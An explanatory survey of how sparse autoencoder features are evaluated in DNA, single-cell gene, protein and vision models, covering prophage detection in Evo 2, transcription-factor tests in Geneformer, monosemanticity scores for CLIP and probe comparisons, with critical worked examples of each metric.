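The Evo 2 team searched for candidate features for a concept using a method explained in the blog post *contrastive feature search*. The method averages each feature's activation over DNA sequences with the concept and over sequences without it, subtracts the second average from the first, and keeps the features with the largest differences. Without the subtraction, the top features might have nothing to do with the concept. For example, a feature for bacterial DNA might average 5 both in the protein-coding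 parts of *E. coli* and in the rest, while a feature for coding DNA averages 2 in the coding parts and 0.1 elsewhere. The bacterial feature has the higher average in coding DNA, but its difference is zero, so the search ranks the coding feature first.

The subtraction only removes what the two groups share. If the sequences with the concept also contain more G and C than the others, a feature for G and C can rank highest. The search therefore produces candidates, which Brixi and colleagues then tested with F1 scores.

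Goodfire reports features in Evo 2 that match coding sequences, exon-intron boundaries, transfer and ribosomal RNA genes, prophages, and elements of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that stores fragments of viral DNA. Other features match alpha helices and beta sheets in the encoded proteins, which is perhaps the most surprising result because Evo 2 is trained only on nucleotides. For the *E. coli* gene *tufB*, Goodfire mapped the helix and sheet features onto the protein structure AlphaFold3 predicts, and they lined up with its helices and sheets.

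Goodfire measured the matches on a larger scale with InterPLM's domain-adjusted F1, which counts a region as found if the feature is active anywhere in it. This rule is even more lenient for DNA than for proteins because the regions can be much longer. A feature active on a random one in a thousand nucleotides would almost certainly score a hit in a prophage of 44,000 nucleotides. For long elements, a good score therefore mostly reflects precision.

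Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* lets anyone browse some of these features on 100 bacterial genomes. It ranks them by how accurately they classify known elements, and many have very high F1 scores. The features shown are a selection of the best matches, so they give little idea of the typical feature among the 32,768.

*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, an ICML 2026 paper, is more systematic. It tests SAEs for Evo 2 on a range of human genome annotations and finds SAE features more interpretable than the raw activations in 42 of 55 evaluations, with an F1 score above 0.7 in 26 of those. Training on several species and on longer stretches of DNA improved the matches to human annotations, which supports Goodfire's decision to mix its data. But features from intermediate layers did particularly well, so a late layer like 26 may not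 be the best place to look for human genomic elements.

### Testing the prophage feature on other genomes

One of the features Brixi and colleagues highlighted, f/19746, is active on prophages in many kinds of prokaryote. The team released the SAE's weights as *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed*, so other groups could check this on other genomes. Lindsey and colleagues ran Evo 2 and the SAE on 80 bacterial genomes that contain 386 verified prophages.

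A feature's signal along a genome is jagged, so it must be converted into continuous regions before it can be compared with prophages. Lindsey and colleagues did this with the clustering procedure they developed for the DNA models in their benchmark. The procedure rescales the signal by its average and spread within each genome, smooths it in both directions, merges peaks that lie close together, and discards regions that are too weak or too short. They then compared the predicted regions with the verified ones.

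They scored the result with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Write TP for true positives, TN for true negatives, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives. Then

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

It is 1 for perfect predictions, about 0 for guesses and −1 for predictions that are always wrong. Its advantage over plain accuracy shows when one class is rare. Suppose that 30 of a genome's 1,000 stretches belong to prophages. A program that never predicts a prophage is 97% accurate but useless, and by convention its MCC is 0. A program that finds 20 of the 30 and raises 10 false alarms is 98% accurate, which sounds hardly any better, but its MCC is

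$$\frac{20 \times 960 - 10 \times 10}{\sqrt{30 \times 30 \times 970 \times 970}} \approx 0.66.$$

This happens to be close to what the Evo 2 feature achieved.

| Method | Average MCC |
|---|---|
| geNomad, an established tool for finding viral DNA | about 0.79 |
| Classifier trained on Evo 2's activations | 0.680 |
| ProkBERT-mini, a DNA model with 110 million parameters | 0.658 |
| GENERanno, another DNA model | 0.648 |
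| Evo 2 SAE feature f/19746 | 0.636 |

The SAE feature, which is clearly related to prophages, performed almost as well as the classifier, even though it gives only one number per nucleotide and Goodfire trained the SAE without labels. Lindsey and colleagues trained the classifier on labelled phage and bacterial DNA, and it could use all 4,096 dimensions of the activation.

But the average hides large differences between genomes. In some, f/19746 was active only in the prophages. In others, it gave a noisy signal along the whole chromosome or was active in a few places unrelated to prophages. Anyone who had looked only at the first group would have overestimated how well the feature identifies prophages.

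The noise has at least two possible explanations. One is that the feature may represent something broader than prophages, such as mobile DNA in general. Bacteria pick up other mobile elements whose composition and structure resemble those of prophages. When Lindsey and colleagues scanned the 80 genomes with all their DNA models, they found 305 candidate regions outside the verified prophages and reviewed each by hand. They judged 47 to be genomic islands or similar mobile elements, and another 113 to have only a weak phage signal.

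Some apparent errors may also be correct. The same review found 22 regions that are probably real phages missing from the reference annotations, and 92 that might be, so every method's MCC is probably a little too low. Missing labels can't explain why the same feature is clean in one genome and noisy in another, unless they are concentrated in the noisy genomes.

The genomes were not used to choose the feature, but Evo 2 may have been trained on them. Its training data covers more than 9 trillion nucleotides from all domains of life and probably includes many of these bacteria or their close relatives.

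### Binding sites in a small DNA model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, Guan, He and Zhang (2025) tested whether a DNA model much smaller than Evo 2 contains recognizable features. They studied HyenaDNA-small-32k, which was trained on the human reference genome. They trained a ReLU-type SAE with an L1 penalty and 8,192 features on the model's third layer, using sequences of 32,000 nucleotides.

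Guan and colleagues then looked for features that match the binding sites of transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on and off by attaching to short DNA patterns called motifs. The labels came from JASPAR, a database of these motifs, and covered human chromosome 14. After removing low-confidence sites, they labelled each nucleotide as inside or outside a site. They counted a feature as active above a cut-off of 0.15 and computed precision, recall and F1.

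Guan and colleagues report features for the motifs of two zinc-finger proteins and one member of the MADS-box class, which is involved in muscle development. Precision was relatively high, but recall varied. A feature with a precision of 0.9 that finds only a fifth of the labelled nucleotides has an F1 of 0.33. Guan and colleagues attribute the variation in recall to the complexity and redundancy of regulatory DNA. The SAE could also cause it by splitting one motif across several narrower features.

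JASPAR's genome-wide sites are places where the DNA resembles a known motif, and a transcription factor doesn't necessarily bind at all of them in a living cell. A match therefore suggests only that the feature responds to a particular pattern of letters. Testing whether HyenaDNA also distinguishes bound sites from the many similar but unbound ones would require labels from binding experiments.

Guan and colleagues also found features for single nucleotides, including f/357, whose peaks coincide with cytosines along a 500-nucleotide stretch of chromosome 14. Such features are much weaker evidence of learning, since InterPLM's SAEs found features for single amino acids even in a network with shuffled weights.

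### Models that read lists of genes

Geneformer and scGPT are trained on measurements of gene activity in tens of millions of single cells, and each token represents a whole gene. Geneformer takes a cell's genes as input in order of how active they are, while scGPT takes each gene together with its measured level. Their features are therefore matched to annotations by which genes they are active on, without having to locate where an annotated region starts and ends in a sequence.

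In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained a TopK SAE with $k = 32$ on each layer of both models. Each SAE had four times as many features as the activations had dimensions, and very few features were dead.

| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Dimensions per activation | 1,152 | 512 |
| Features per layer | 4,608 | 2,048 |
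| Live features, all layers | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Dead features | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Variation in activations explained, average | 81.7% | 90.2% |
| Live features with an annotation | 52.4% | 31.0% |

To annotate a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes with the highest average activation and compared them with five databases, which list genes that belong to the same biological process, have proteins that interact, or are regulated by the same transcription factor. Kendiukhov then tested whether the 20 genes overlapped with a listed set more than 20 random genes would, correcting for the large number of sets. One significant overlap counted as a match. For instance, a Geneformer feature whose top genes include CDK1 and CDC20 matches the sets for cell division.

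This kind of match is easier to get than a good F1 score. If six of a feature's top 20 genes belong to a process that involves 200 genes, the overlap is highly significant, but the feature might not respond to the other 194 and might respond to much outside the process. The 52.4% is therefore not comparable with InterPLM's share of below 20%.

Geneformer's annotated share was highest in the first layer, at 58.6%. It fell to 45.4% in the middle of the network, rose again to about 56% and ended at 47.0%. Kendiukhov interprets this as a progression from molecular machinery through abstract computation to broader cellular programs. The high share in the first layer also has a simpler explanation, because activations there still depend mainly on which gene the token is, and genes that work together may already have similar input vectors.

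Kendiukhov also concludes that Geneformer packs at least 82,525 concepts into 1,152 dimensions, a ratio of more than 70, but this count adds up 18 layers, each with its own 1,152 dimensions. Within a layer the ratio is 4, because Kendiukhov set the dictionary size to four times the dimension. The paper also claims that 99.8% of the features are invisible to a standard linear method, meaning that their directions don't closely match any of the 50 main axes of variation in their layer. This is weaker than it sounds, because the feature directions are nearly at right angles to one another. Only about two of them can lie close to any one axis, so at least 97% of the features would have failed this test anyway.

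Kendiukhov then tested whether the annotated features affect Geneformer's output by setting 50 of them to zero, one at a time, in layer 11. For the median feature, the output changed 2.36 times as much for genes in the matching set as for other genes. In scGPT the ratio was 0.98, which is almost no difference, but Kendiukhov had to replace the real activity levels with a constant there, which may have made the test unreliable.

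#### The perturbation test

Genes that are active in the same cells often belong to the same process, so a model can learn which genes are active together without learning which gene controls which. To distinguish the two, Kendiukhov used data from an experiment in which biologists turned down one gene at a time in K562 cells, a human leukaemia line. He selected 100 of these genes, including 48 transcription factors with known targets, and ran Geneformer on 20 altered cells per gene. He then looked for features whose strength differed clearly between altered and unaltered cells. For each transcription factor, he checked whether the top genes of these features included more of its known targets than expected.

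For 92 of the 100 changes, at least one feature responded, so the activations do reflect changes to the cell. But the responding features pointed to the right targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors (6.2%), below the 30% that Kendiukhov had set as the mark for success.

The problem might have been the SAE's training data, which came only from K562 cells, and these don't use all transcription factors. He therefore trained another SAE on a mixture of K562 cells and cells from the immune system, kidney and lung. This raised the count to 5 of 48, but none of the five was among the original three. If the SAEs were finding real representations of particular factors, at least some of the original three should have recurred, so the few matches may well be luck.

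Kendiukhov concludes that the limit lies in Geneformer and that the model encodes almost no regulatory logic. The evidence is suggestive, but the test is insensitive. On average, only about 2.5 features responded to each change, so there were few chances to match the right targets, and the database he used lists only a fraction of the true targets. Changing the SAE's training data rules out only one other explanation. The dictionary could also be too small, for example.

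A positive result would also have been hard to interpret. Geneformer was given cells in which the transcription factor's gene had already been turned down, so any effect on its targets was present in the input. Features for those targets could have responded to the change in the targets' activity even if the model encoded no link to the transcription factor. Having the model predict the effect from an unaltered cell would be a more direct test. The contrast between the two results is still useful because it shows that a feature's match with a biological process is little evidence that the model has learned which genes control which.

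### Choosing and displaying features on the same data

*Position* (2026) argues that research on genomic models must move beyond anecdotal evaluation of interpretability methods. A common example is a plot of one feature closely matching one genomic element, drawn from the same data in which the researchers found the feature.

Such a plot proves little because there are so many features to choose from. Even if none of the 32,768 features in the Evo 2 SAE were related to antibiotic resistance, each feature's average would differ slightly between resistance genes and other genes by chance. If the features vary independently, the largest of these differences will typically be about four standard errors above zero. A difference of that size would be strong evidence for a feature chosen in advance, but it is expected from noise alone for the best of 32,768. A bar chart of only that feature would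 look as convincing as one showing a real association. Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026) used the same dataset to select and plot two Evo 2 features for resistance to macrolide antibiotics. For this reason, in *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, they call the features candidate associations that still need independent validation.

Automating the search makes such candidates easier to produce. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a toolkit for DNA models, trains an SAE on a model's activations and then fits regressions between the SAE's features and outside measurements, such as the presence of a motif or the result of an experiment. Its documentation describes this as an initial step, not a fully validated tool for biological discovery.

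Choosing a layer by inspection has a similar but milder effect, because the matches then come from whichever layer happened to look best. Training an SAE on every layer and reporting the results for all of them avoids this. Kendiukhov did this for both gene-list models, and *Hidden State Genomics* covers all 24 encoder layers of another DNA model, Nucleotide Transformer v2.

To keep the choice of features from biasing the score, researchers can choose the feature and its cut-off on one set of sequences and score them on another, as Simon and Zou did with the two halves of their protein data. Guan and colleagues describe no such split for their binding sites. Close relatives are as much of a problem in genomes as in proteins, because two strains of the same bacterium can share long stretches of almost identical DNA. Lindsey and colleagues therefore grouped similar sequences before splitting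 the data for their phage classifiers, and put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set.

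## Judging what features in vision models respond to

Photographs are easier to judge by eye than proteins or DNA, so researchers often judge a visual feature by looking at the images or patches that activate it most strongly. They also compare features with labelled concepts, as in the protein and DNA studies, or have a separate model score how similar a feature's most strongly activating images are to one another. These methods can lead to different conclusions about the same feature.

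### Curve detectors missing among the neurons

InceptionV1 is a convolutional image classifier that Google published in 2014. It computes an activation at each position of a grid laid over the picture. In 2020 Cammarata and colleagues described a family of its neurons that respond to curved edges. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves at a particular orientation, but there are some orientations at which none of them responds strongly.

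If the network represents curves in superposition, the missing curve detectors could be spread across several neurons, and an SAE might recover them. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) tested this by training ReLU SAEs on five early layers. The known curve detectors are concentrated in one branch of the mixed3b layer, and the SAE for that branch had eight times as many features as the branch has neurons.

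Gorton measured orientation with Cammarata and colleagues' method, which generates artificial curves with known orientations and radii. Gorton recorded how strongly each neuron and feature responded to each curve, in standard deviations of its activation, and plotted the response against orientation. Some features closely matched the known neurons, while others peaked at orientations in the gaps between those neurons' peaks.

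This is a strong test because the drawings differ only in the curve's orientation and radius, whereas a photograph of a curve also contains an object, a background and colours, any of which might activate the feature. The drawings also show which orientations a feature does not respond to, and the photographs that activate it most strongly can't show that. The gaps among the neurons were known beforehand, so they determined which orientations the missing detectors should prefer.

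The results are only examples. Gorton calls the paper a very early report, plots only a subset of the new detectors, and doesn't claim to have tested the findings systematically. A feature that responds to drawn curves might also respond to something else in photographs.

The SAE didn't always separate mixed neurons cleanly either. One neuron in mixed3b responds to curves at two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three features: one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton trained SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty, the maximum activation of the third feature fell and that of the other two rose. This suggests that the third feature reflects a shortcoming of the first SAE rather than a concept that InceptionV1 uses.

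### What the strongest images leave out

Gorton also looked at photographs, including ones that activated a feature only weakly. For each feature, Gorton divided the range from zero to its maximum activation into ten equal intervals and sampled images from every interval.

The usual grid of the images that activate a feature most strongly can leave out most of the feature's activity. If a feature is active on 5,000 images, the top 16 are only 0.3% of them. All 16 might show green parrots, while the feature also responds, a third as strongly, to lawns, lettuces and green cars. "Green" would then be a better name than "parrot", but the grid would not show this. Later layers receive the weak activations as well as the strong ones, so a name that fits only the strong ones is a poor guide to what the feature contributes.

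### Scoring the similarity of a feature's images

Looking through ten intervals for each of thousands of features takes too long. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monosemanticity score that a computer can calculate for every feature. The score measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another, giving more weight to images that activate it strongly.

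They first rescale the feature's activation on each image $i$ so that it runs from 0 to 1 over the whole image set. Call the result $a_i$. A separate vision model then converts each image into a vector, and the similarity $s_{ij}$ of two images is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The score is the average similarity over all pairs, with each pair weighted by the product of its two activations:

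$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} a_i a_j\, s_{ij}}{\sum_{i \neq j} a_i a_j}.$$

Suppose a feature is active on only three images in a large set. Two show parrots, with rescaled activations of 1 and 0.8, and the third shows a ruler, with a rescaled activation of 0.2. Pairs that include any other image have a weight of zero, so three pairs are left.

| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
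| Parrot 1 and parrot 2 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.720 |
| Parrot 1 and ruler | 1 × 0.2 = 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.020 |
| Parrot 2 and ruler | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.032 |
| Sum | 1.16 | | 0.772 |

The score is 0.772 / 1.16 ≈ 0.67. If the ruler activated the feature as strongly as the second parrot does, the score would fall to 0.41.

The score can also reveal weak activations that a grid of top images would not show. Suppose the feature had an activation of 0.2 on 100 unrelated images instead of on one ruler, and each of these had a similarity of 0.1 to every other image. The score would be only about 0.10, even though the two images with the strongest activations would still be parrots.

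The equation printed in the paper divides by the number of image pairs, $N(N-1)$, while the one above divides by the sum of the weights. With the printed version, a sparse feature could never score close to 1, because pairs with an inactive image would add nothing to the sum but would still count in the divisor. Pach and colleagues describe the score as a weighted average and report values of up to 1.00, so they presumably divided by the sum of the weights.

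### Results for CLIP

Pach and colleagues trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on a large CLIP model, using photographs from ImageNet, a dataset of labelled images in 1,000 classes. For scoring, they used the activation of CLIP's class token, an extra token that gathers information about the whole image. About 20 features were active per image. The table gives their results for Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP's final output, which has 768 dimensions. They calculated every score twice, once with DINOv2 as the separate vision model and once with a smaller CLIP model.

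| | Neurons | 768 features | 3,072 features | 12,288 features | 49,152 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, DINOv2 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Best score, DINOv2 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Average score, small CLIP | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Best score, small CLIP | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

Even an SAE with no more features than CLIP has dimensions scores higher than the neurons, so the improvement doesn't come only from having more units to choose from. Stricter sparsity raises the average score further, but the SAE then accounts for less of the variation in the activations. With one active feature per image, the average score was 0.37 and the SAE accounted for 31% of the variation, compared with 0.07 and 75% with 50 active features.

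The comparison with neurons probably exaggerates the difference. A typical neuron has some middling value on nearly every image, perhaps 0.5 after rescaling. Even if its 50 strongest images all showed koalas, pairs of those images would carry a tiny fraction of the total weight over 50,000 images, and the score would be close to the average similarity of two random images. The neurons' scores barely vary (0.0135, with a standard deviation of 0.0002), which fits this explanation. A score of 0.01 is therefore not evidence that a neuron's strongest images are unrelated.

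The perfect scores in the largest dictionary should also be interpreted cautiously. With 49,152 features and about 22 active per image, the average feature is active on about 23 of the 50,000 test images, and many must be active on fewer. If a feature is active on just two images, its score is the similarity between them, so two near-duplicates would give it a score close to 1.

Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgement. They showed people two grids, each with the 16 images that most strongly activated one feature or neuron, and asked which grid looked more similar and focused on the same thing. They collected three answers to each of 1,000 such questions, from a total of 71 people, and took the majority. The majority agreed with the score in 79% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement was 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and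 more than 90% when they differed by more than 0.8.

The score therefore matches people's impressions when the difference is large. But the participants saw only the images that activated each feature most strongly, so the study doesn't test whether the score handles weak activations well. The features also all came from the last layer of a network, where activations are most likely to reflect whole objects.

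### The scoring model has its own notion of similarity

The neurons in the table have an average score of 0.01 when computed with DINOv2 and 0.48 when computed with the small CLIP model on the same images. The scores differ because CLIP assigns two random photographs a much higher similarity than DINOv2 does. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with others from the same model and image set.

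Changing the scoring model changes more than the scale of the scores, because each model is sensitive to different kinds of resemblance. For example, cups, car wheels and snails all have curved edges, but a model that compares whole photographs will probably rate them as dissimilar. A curve detector would then get a low monosemanticity score even though Gorton's drawings show it to be specific. This may partly explain why SAE features from a middle layer of CLIP had lower average scores (0.03 to 0.06) than those from its last few layers (0.12 to 0.23). The middle-layer features might be less specific, or they might represent shapes and textures that DINOv2's similarity scores don't capture.

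The score also favours narrow concepts. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on photographs of plants, animals and other organisms, with five groups of features whose sizes matched the levels of biological classification from kingdom to family. The average score rose from 0.06 in the first group, which is meant to hold the broadest features, to 0.24 in the last. A feature for all birds would score lower than one for parrots because its images would vary more, even if each feature responded to a single concept.

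### Comparing features with labelled concepts

Labelled images let researchers judge features without a scoring model. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used two labelled datasets. CUB contains photographs of birds labelled for 312 attributes, such as wing colour or bill shape. COCO contains everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. The researchers trained four types of SAE on the class tokens of CLIP and DINOv2, with dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features.

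Klotz and colleagues counted a feature as active on an image if its value was above zero, and calculated its F1 score for each label. Because an SAE may split one concept across several features, they also tested combinations of up to three, counting the label as predicted if any of them was active. They chose the feature that best fit the label first, then added features that best fit the labelled images still missing. If three features each cover a different third of the birds with striped bellies and no other birds, each has an F1 of only 0.5, but together they have an F1 of 1. Combinations matched labels better than single features for every type of SAE. Larger dictionaries get better matches by chance, so they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

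#### Editing one attribute at a time

A feature could still match a label because it responds to something that accompanies what the label names. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. In 2,933 pairs of bird pictures, the generator changed one attribute, such as replacing a plain breast with a spotted one. In 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes, it removed one kind of object.

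The score for these pairs measures how often the matched features switch on or off as they should. Suppose a bird changes from plain to spotted in 100 pairs. The features for "spotted" switch on in 60 pairs and off in 5, a net change of +0.55. The features for "plain" switch off in 50 and on in 10, a net change of −0.40. The score is 0.55 − (−0.40) = 0.95, out of a maximum of 2. For the everyday scenes, where objects are only removed, the maximum is 1.

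This test is similar to Gorton's, but it uses realistic pictures, which allow less control. When reviewers checked a sample of bird edits that had passed the automatic filter, they rejected 10.7%. Features matched to attributes that the edits were not meant to change also switched on or off in about 21% of cases for the birds, against 12% for the everyday scenes. Klotz and colleagues regard this as low, but it means that a feature's response to an edit is not always specific to the edited attribute.

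#### Where labels, edits and similarity disagree

Klotz and colleagues ran each measure on trained SAEs, on an untrained TopK SAE and on random activations. Without training, the label-matching score fell clearly and the score for edited pairs dropped almost to zero, but the average monosemanticity score barely changed. On CUB this may be because every picture shows a bird, so even randomly chosen images are alike. But COCO's scenes are much more varied, and the score was no better there for telling whether an SAE had been trained.

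This doesn't contradict Pach and colleagues' finding that SAE features outscore neurons, because they made a different comparison, but it raises the possibility that sparse selection accounts for part of the gain. Even an untrained TopK SAE activates a feature only on images whose activations point in roughly the same direction, and another vision model may well give those images similar embeddings. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that the score was designed for single features, not for averaging over a whole SAE.

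Label matching and the response to edits also gave conflicting results. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's activations for birds, label matching improved up to a size of 2,048 features, while the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Across the SAEs for everyday scenes, the response to edits had almost no correlation with label matching that used combinations of features, and a negative correlation with matching that used single features.

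Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes for this reason, but the advice may not apply in other settings. The decline was milder with DINOv2, and among Matryoshka SAEs trained on its bird activations, the largest ones responded best to edits. CUB may also be too small to train large dictionaries. As the BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries grew, they reconstructed unseen bird pictures less well, a sign of overfitting.

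The methods can disagree about individual features. The feature that best matched COCO's "sports ball" label responded most strongly to four tennis scenes, one of which had no visible ball. It would look like a good tennis feature by eye or by a similarity score, but it is a flawed ball feature when judged by its label. On CUB, the four strongest images for "orange upperparts" all showed birds with orange plumage, but three of the birds were orange underneath. The features seem to represent orange regardless of where it appears on the bird, so the label makes them look worse than they are. In other cases the label was wrong, as with a bird that had a striped breast but no label for it.

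### Testing the linear representation hypothesis

SAEs rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an activation is a sum of a few nearly perpendicular directions, each representing a concept people can recognize. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) point out that SAE training encourages the sum to be sparse but only assumes that the directions represent recognizable concepts. They tested whether SAEs that score well on one of the usual measures of quality also score well on the others.

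The study involved training 27 SAEs, one for each combination of three designs, three vision models (a standard vision transformer, DINOv2, and SigLIP, which is related to CLIP) and three image datasets. The designs were an ordinary ReLU SAE, a TopK SAE and a matching pursuit SAE, which picks features one at a time to explain whatever is still missing from the reconstruction.

To score how well people could understand a feature, they adapted to images the describe-and-predict test that Cunningham and colleagues had applied to language models:

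1. A captioning model describes each square of a 4-by-4 grid laid over an image.
2. A language model receives the captions and activations for five of the feature's ten strongest images and infers what the feature represents.
3. The language model then predicts the activations for the other five strongest images and five random ones, using only their captions and its own description.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

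When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions, the score of one SAE fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the score does depend on what the captions say. They also had 16 people do the same task for two features, one for branches and one for water. The language model's scores for individual images had a correlation of 0.62 with people's scores, but this is based on only 14 images (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

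The table averages their results for each design over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

| SAE design | Share of features active | Variation explained | Monosemanticity score | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50% | 96% | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 94% | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 95% | 0.006 | 0.35 |

All three designs reconstruct the activations about equally well, but the two interpretability scores rank them differently. Matching pursuit ranks first by description and last by similarity. Of the 27 SAEs, the one with the highest description score (0.43) had the second-lowest monosemanticity score (0.001). Across all 27, neither score correlated strongly with the other or with any of the remaining measures.

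Part of this disagreement may come from how Chiaburu and colleagues calculated the monosemanticity score. They attribute their low values, compared with those of Pach and colleagues, to training on patches instead of whole images. The formula that divides by the number of image pairs would also produce low values, with the lowest for the sparsest SAEs, which is the pattern in the table. With that formula, a feature active on a tenth of the images could not score above about 0.01.

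The hypothesis also implies that sparse features and nearly perpendicular directions should occur together. Chiaburu and colleagues found the opposite. They measured the greatest overlap between any two feature directions in a dictionary, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. This overlap was between 0.75 and 1 for the TopK and matching pursuit SAEs, and between 0.21 and 0.31 for the much denser ReLU SAEs.

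However, the ReLU SAEs may not have learned their directions at all. The overlap was 0.3146 on all three datasets for DINOv2, and 0.2111 on all three for the other two models. SAEs trained on different images should have different dictionaries, so identical figures suggest that the directions hardly moved from their random starting values. Half of the features were active at a time, which is also what one would expect from an encoder with random weights. If so, the comparison is little evidence against the hypothesis, and features that the SAE barely learned can get a description score of 0.26.

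The study therefore does not settle whether vision models represent concepts as directions, but it gives good reason not to use reconstruction error, or any single interpretability score, in place of the other measures.

### Local and image-wide features in CLIP

A feature that responds to dogs may depend on a patch of fur or on the whole scene. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, distinguished these cases by shifting the image slightly. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32 times as many features as dimensions on patch tokens from the final layers of three CLIP models.

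For each feature, the five images that activated it most strongly were each cropped twice, with one crop shifted one patch down and to the right. Most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels but at different positions, and the patches around the edge differ. If a feature depends on what is in a patch, its activity should stay on that patch, but if it depends on the wider context, its activity may move elsewhere.

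Ro and colleagues measured the movement with the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance a feature's activation would have to move to turn its pattern over the shared patches in one crop into its pattern in the other. They divided this distance by the diagonal of the shared grid and averaged the result over the five images. A feature that stays in the same place scores 0. For a model with 14 by 14 patches, the crops share 13 by 13. If a feature is active on one patch in the first crop and on a patch three columns and four rows away in the second, the distance is 5 and the score is 5 / (13√2) ≈ 0.27.

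Most features had low scores, but all three models also had separate peaks at high scores. Ro and colleagues call the low-scoring features local and the high-scoring ones global, and their tests removing each group supported the distinction.

The idea came from studying outlier tokens, patches whose activations are far larger than those of other patches. These are different from the outlier dimensions that leave features dead. Earlier work had found that outlier tokens tend to appear in areas with little detail, such as plain backgrounds, and to lose information about their own patch while holding information about the whole image. In the smallest of the three CLIP models, the class token's attention to outlier tokens moved by an average of 5.4 patches after a one-patch shift, compared with 2.5 patches for its attention to other tokens.

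A high score is evidence that a feature depends on context, but a low score doesn't always mean the feature is local. A feature that responds equally on every patch of an indoor scene would score 0 because it has the same even pattern in both crops, although it represents the whole scene. The score also depends on the five images that activate the feature most strongly, so it could miss a feature that behaves differently when weakly active.

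The distinction affects how far one can trust pictures of the patches that activate a feature most strongly. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) connected vision models to a language model and read the image tokens with SAEs trained on text. For the strongest features that named an object in the picture, they checked whether the token with the highest activation lay inside that object's bounding box.

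| Vision model | Share of tokens inside the right object |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 20% |
| I-JEPA | 70% |
| DINOv2 | 93% |

These are text features in a small language model, and CLIP did somewhat better with larger language models, so the figures don't apply directly to SAEs trained on CLIP. But they support the same conclusion as the shifted crops. In CLIP, a patch of empty wall can strongly activate a feature for cats because there is a cat elsewhere in the picture. Someone who saw only the patches with the strongest activations might conclude that the feature responds to walls.

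## Predicting measured properties from features

Researchers also test whether features help predict facts about the input, such as the temperature at which a protein unfolds or whether a suspected mutation is real. They train one probe on the features and another of the same kind on the raw activations, then compare the two on held-out data.

### How the comparison works

The probe is usually linear. To predict a measured value such as a melting temperature, ridge regression chooses weights $w_i$ and a constant $c$ that minimize

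$$\sum_p \Big(y_p - c - \sum_i w_i \bar z_{p,i}\Big)^2 + \alpha \sum_i w_i^2 .$$

Here $y_p$ is the measured value for protein $p$, and $\bar z_{p,i}$ is the average strength of feature $i$ over the protein's amino acids. The second term penalizes large weights. Without it, a probe on 10,000 features could fit a few hundred measurements perfectly and still predict new ones badly. The baseline probe uses the raw activation, averaged the same way.

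A linear probe may do better with features than with activations, even though the features contain no extra information, because the SAE removes negative or small values before the averaging. Suppose the values along one direction are 3, −1, −1 and −1 on the four amino acids of one protein, and 0 on all four amino acids of another. Both averages are 0, so a probe on averaged activations can't use this direction to tell the proteins apart. A ReLU feature for the same direction sets the negative values to zero first, so its averages are 0.75 and 0.

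Comparing predictions from features with predictions from raw activations can support two claims. One is that features predict better. The other is that they predict about as well, and people can also see which features the prediction relied on. Similar performance is enough for the second claim, but only if people can recognize what the features with large weights represent.

### Four protein properties

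Adams and colleagues compared probes on four tasks, using their InterProt SAEs for ESM-2. For each task, they split the data so that similar sequences did not appear in both the training and test sets.

| Property | Data | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Helix, strand or other, for each amino acid | TAPE, a standard benchmark | 25% sequence identity |
| Location in the cell | Eukaryotic proteins from UniProt | By evolutionary relationship |
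| Melting temperature | 48,000 proteins from 13 species | 25% sequence identity |
| Successful production in hamster cells | 2,165 proteins that human cells secrete | 40% sequence identity |

The feature probes scored about as well as the probes on raw activations in all layers, and for helices and strands they did better in most layers. Averaging can't explain this advantage, because these labels apply to single amino acids. Adams and colleagues attribute the advantage to the large number of features for secondary structure.

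They then looked up the features with the largest weights. For proteins in the cell nucleus, one such feature is active on a known type of nuclear localization signal made of two clusters of lysine and arginine joined by a linker. The feature marks both clusters whatever the linker's length. For proteins outside the cell, the top feature marks the point where the cell cuts off the signal peptide, a short segment at the start of a protein that directs its export.

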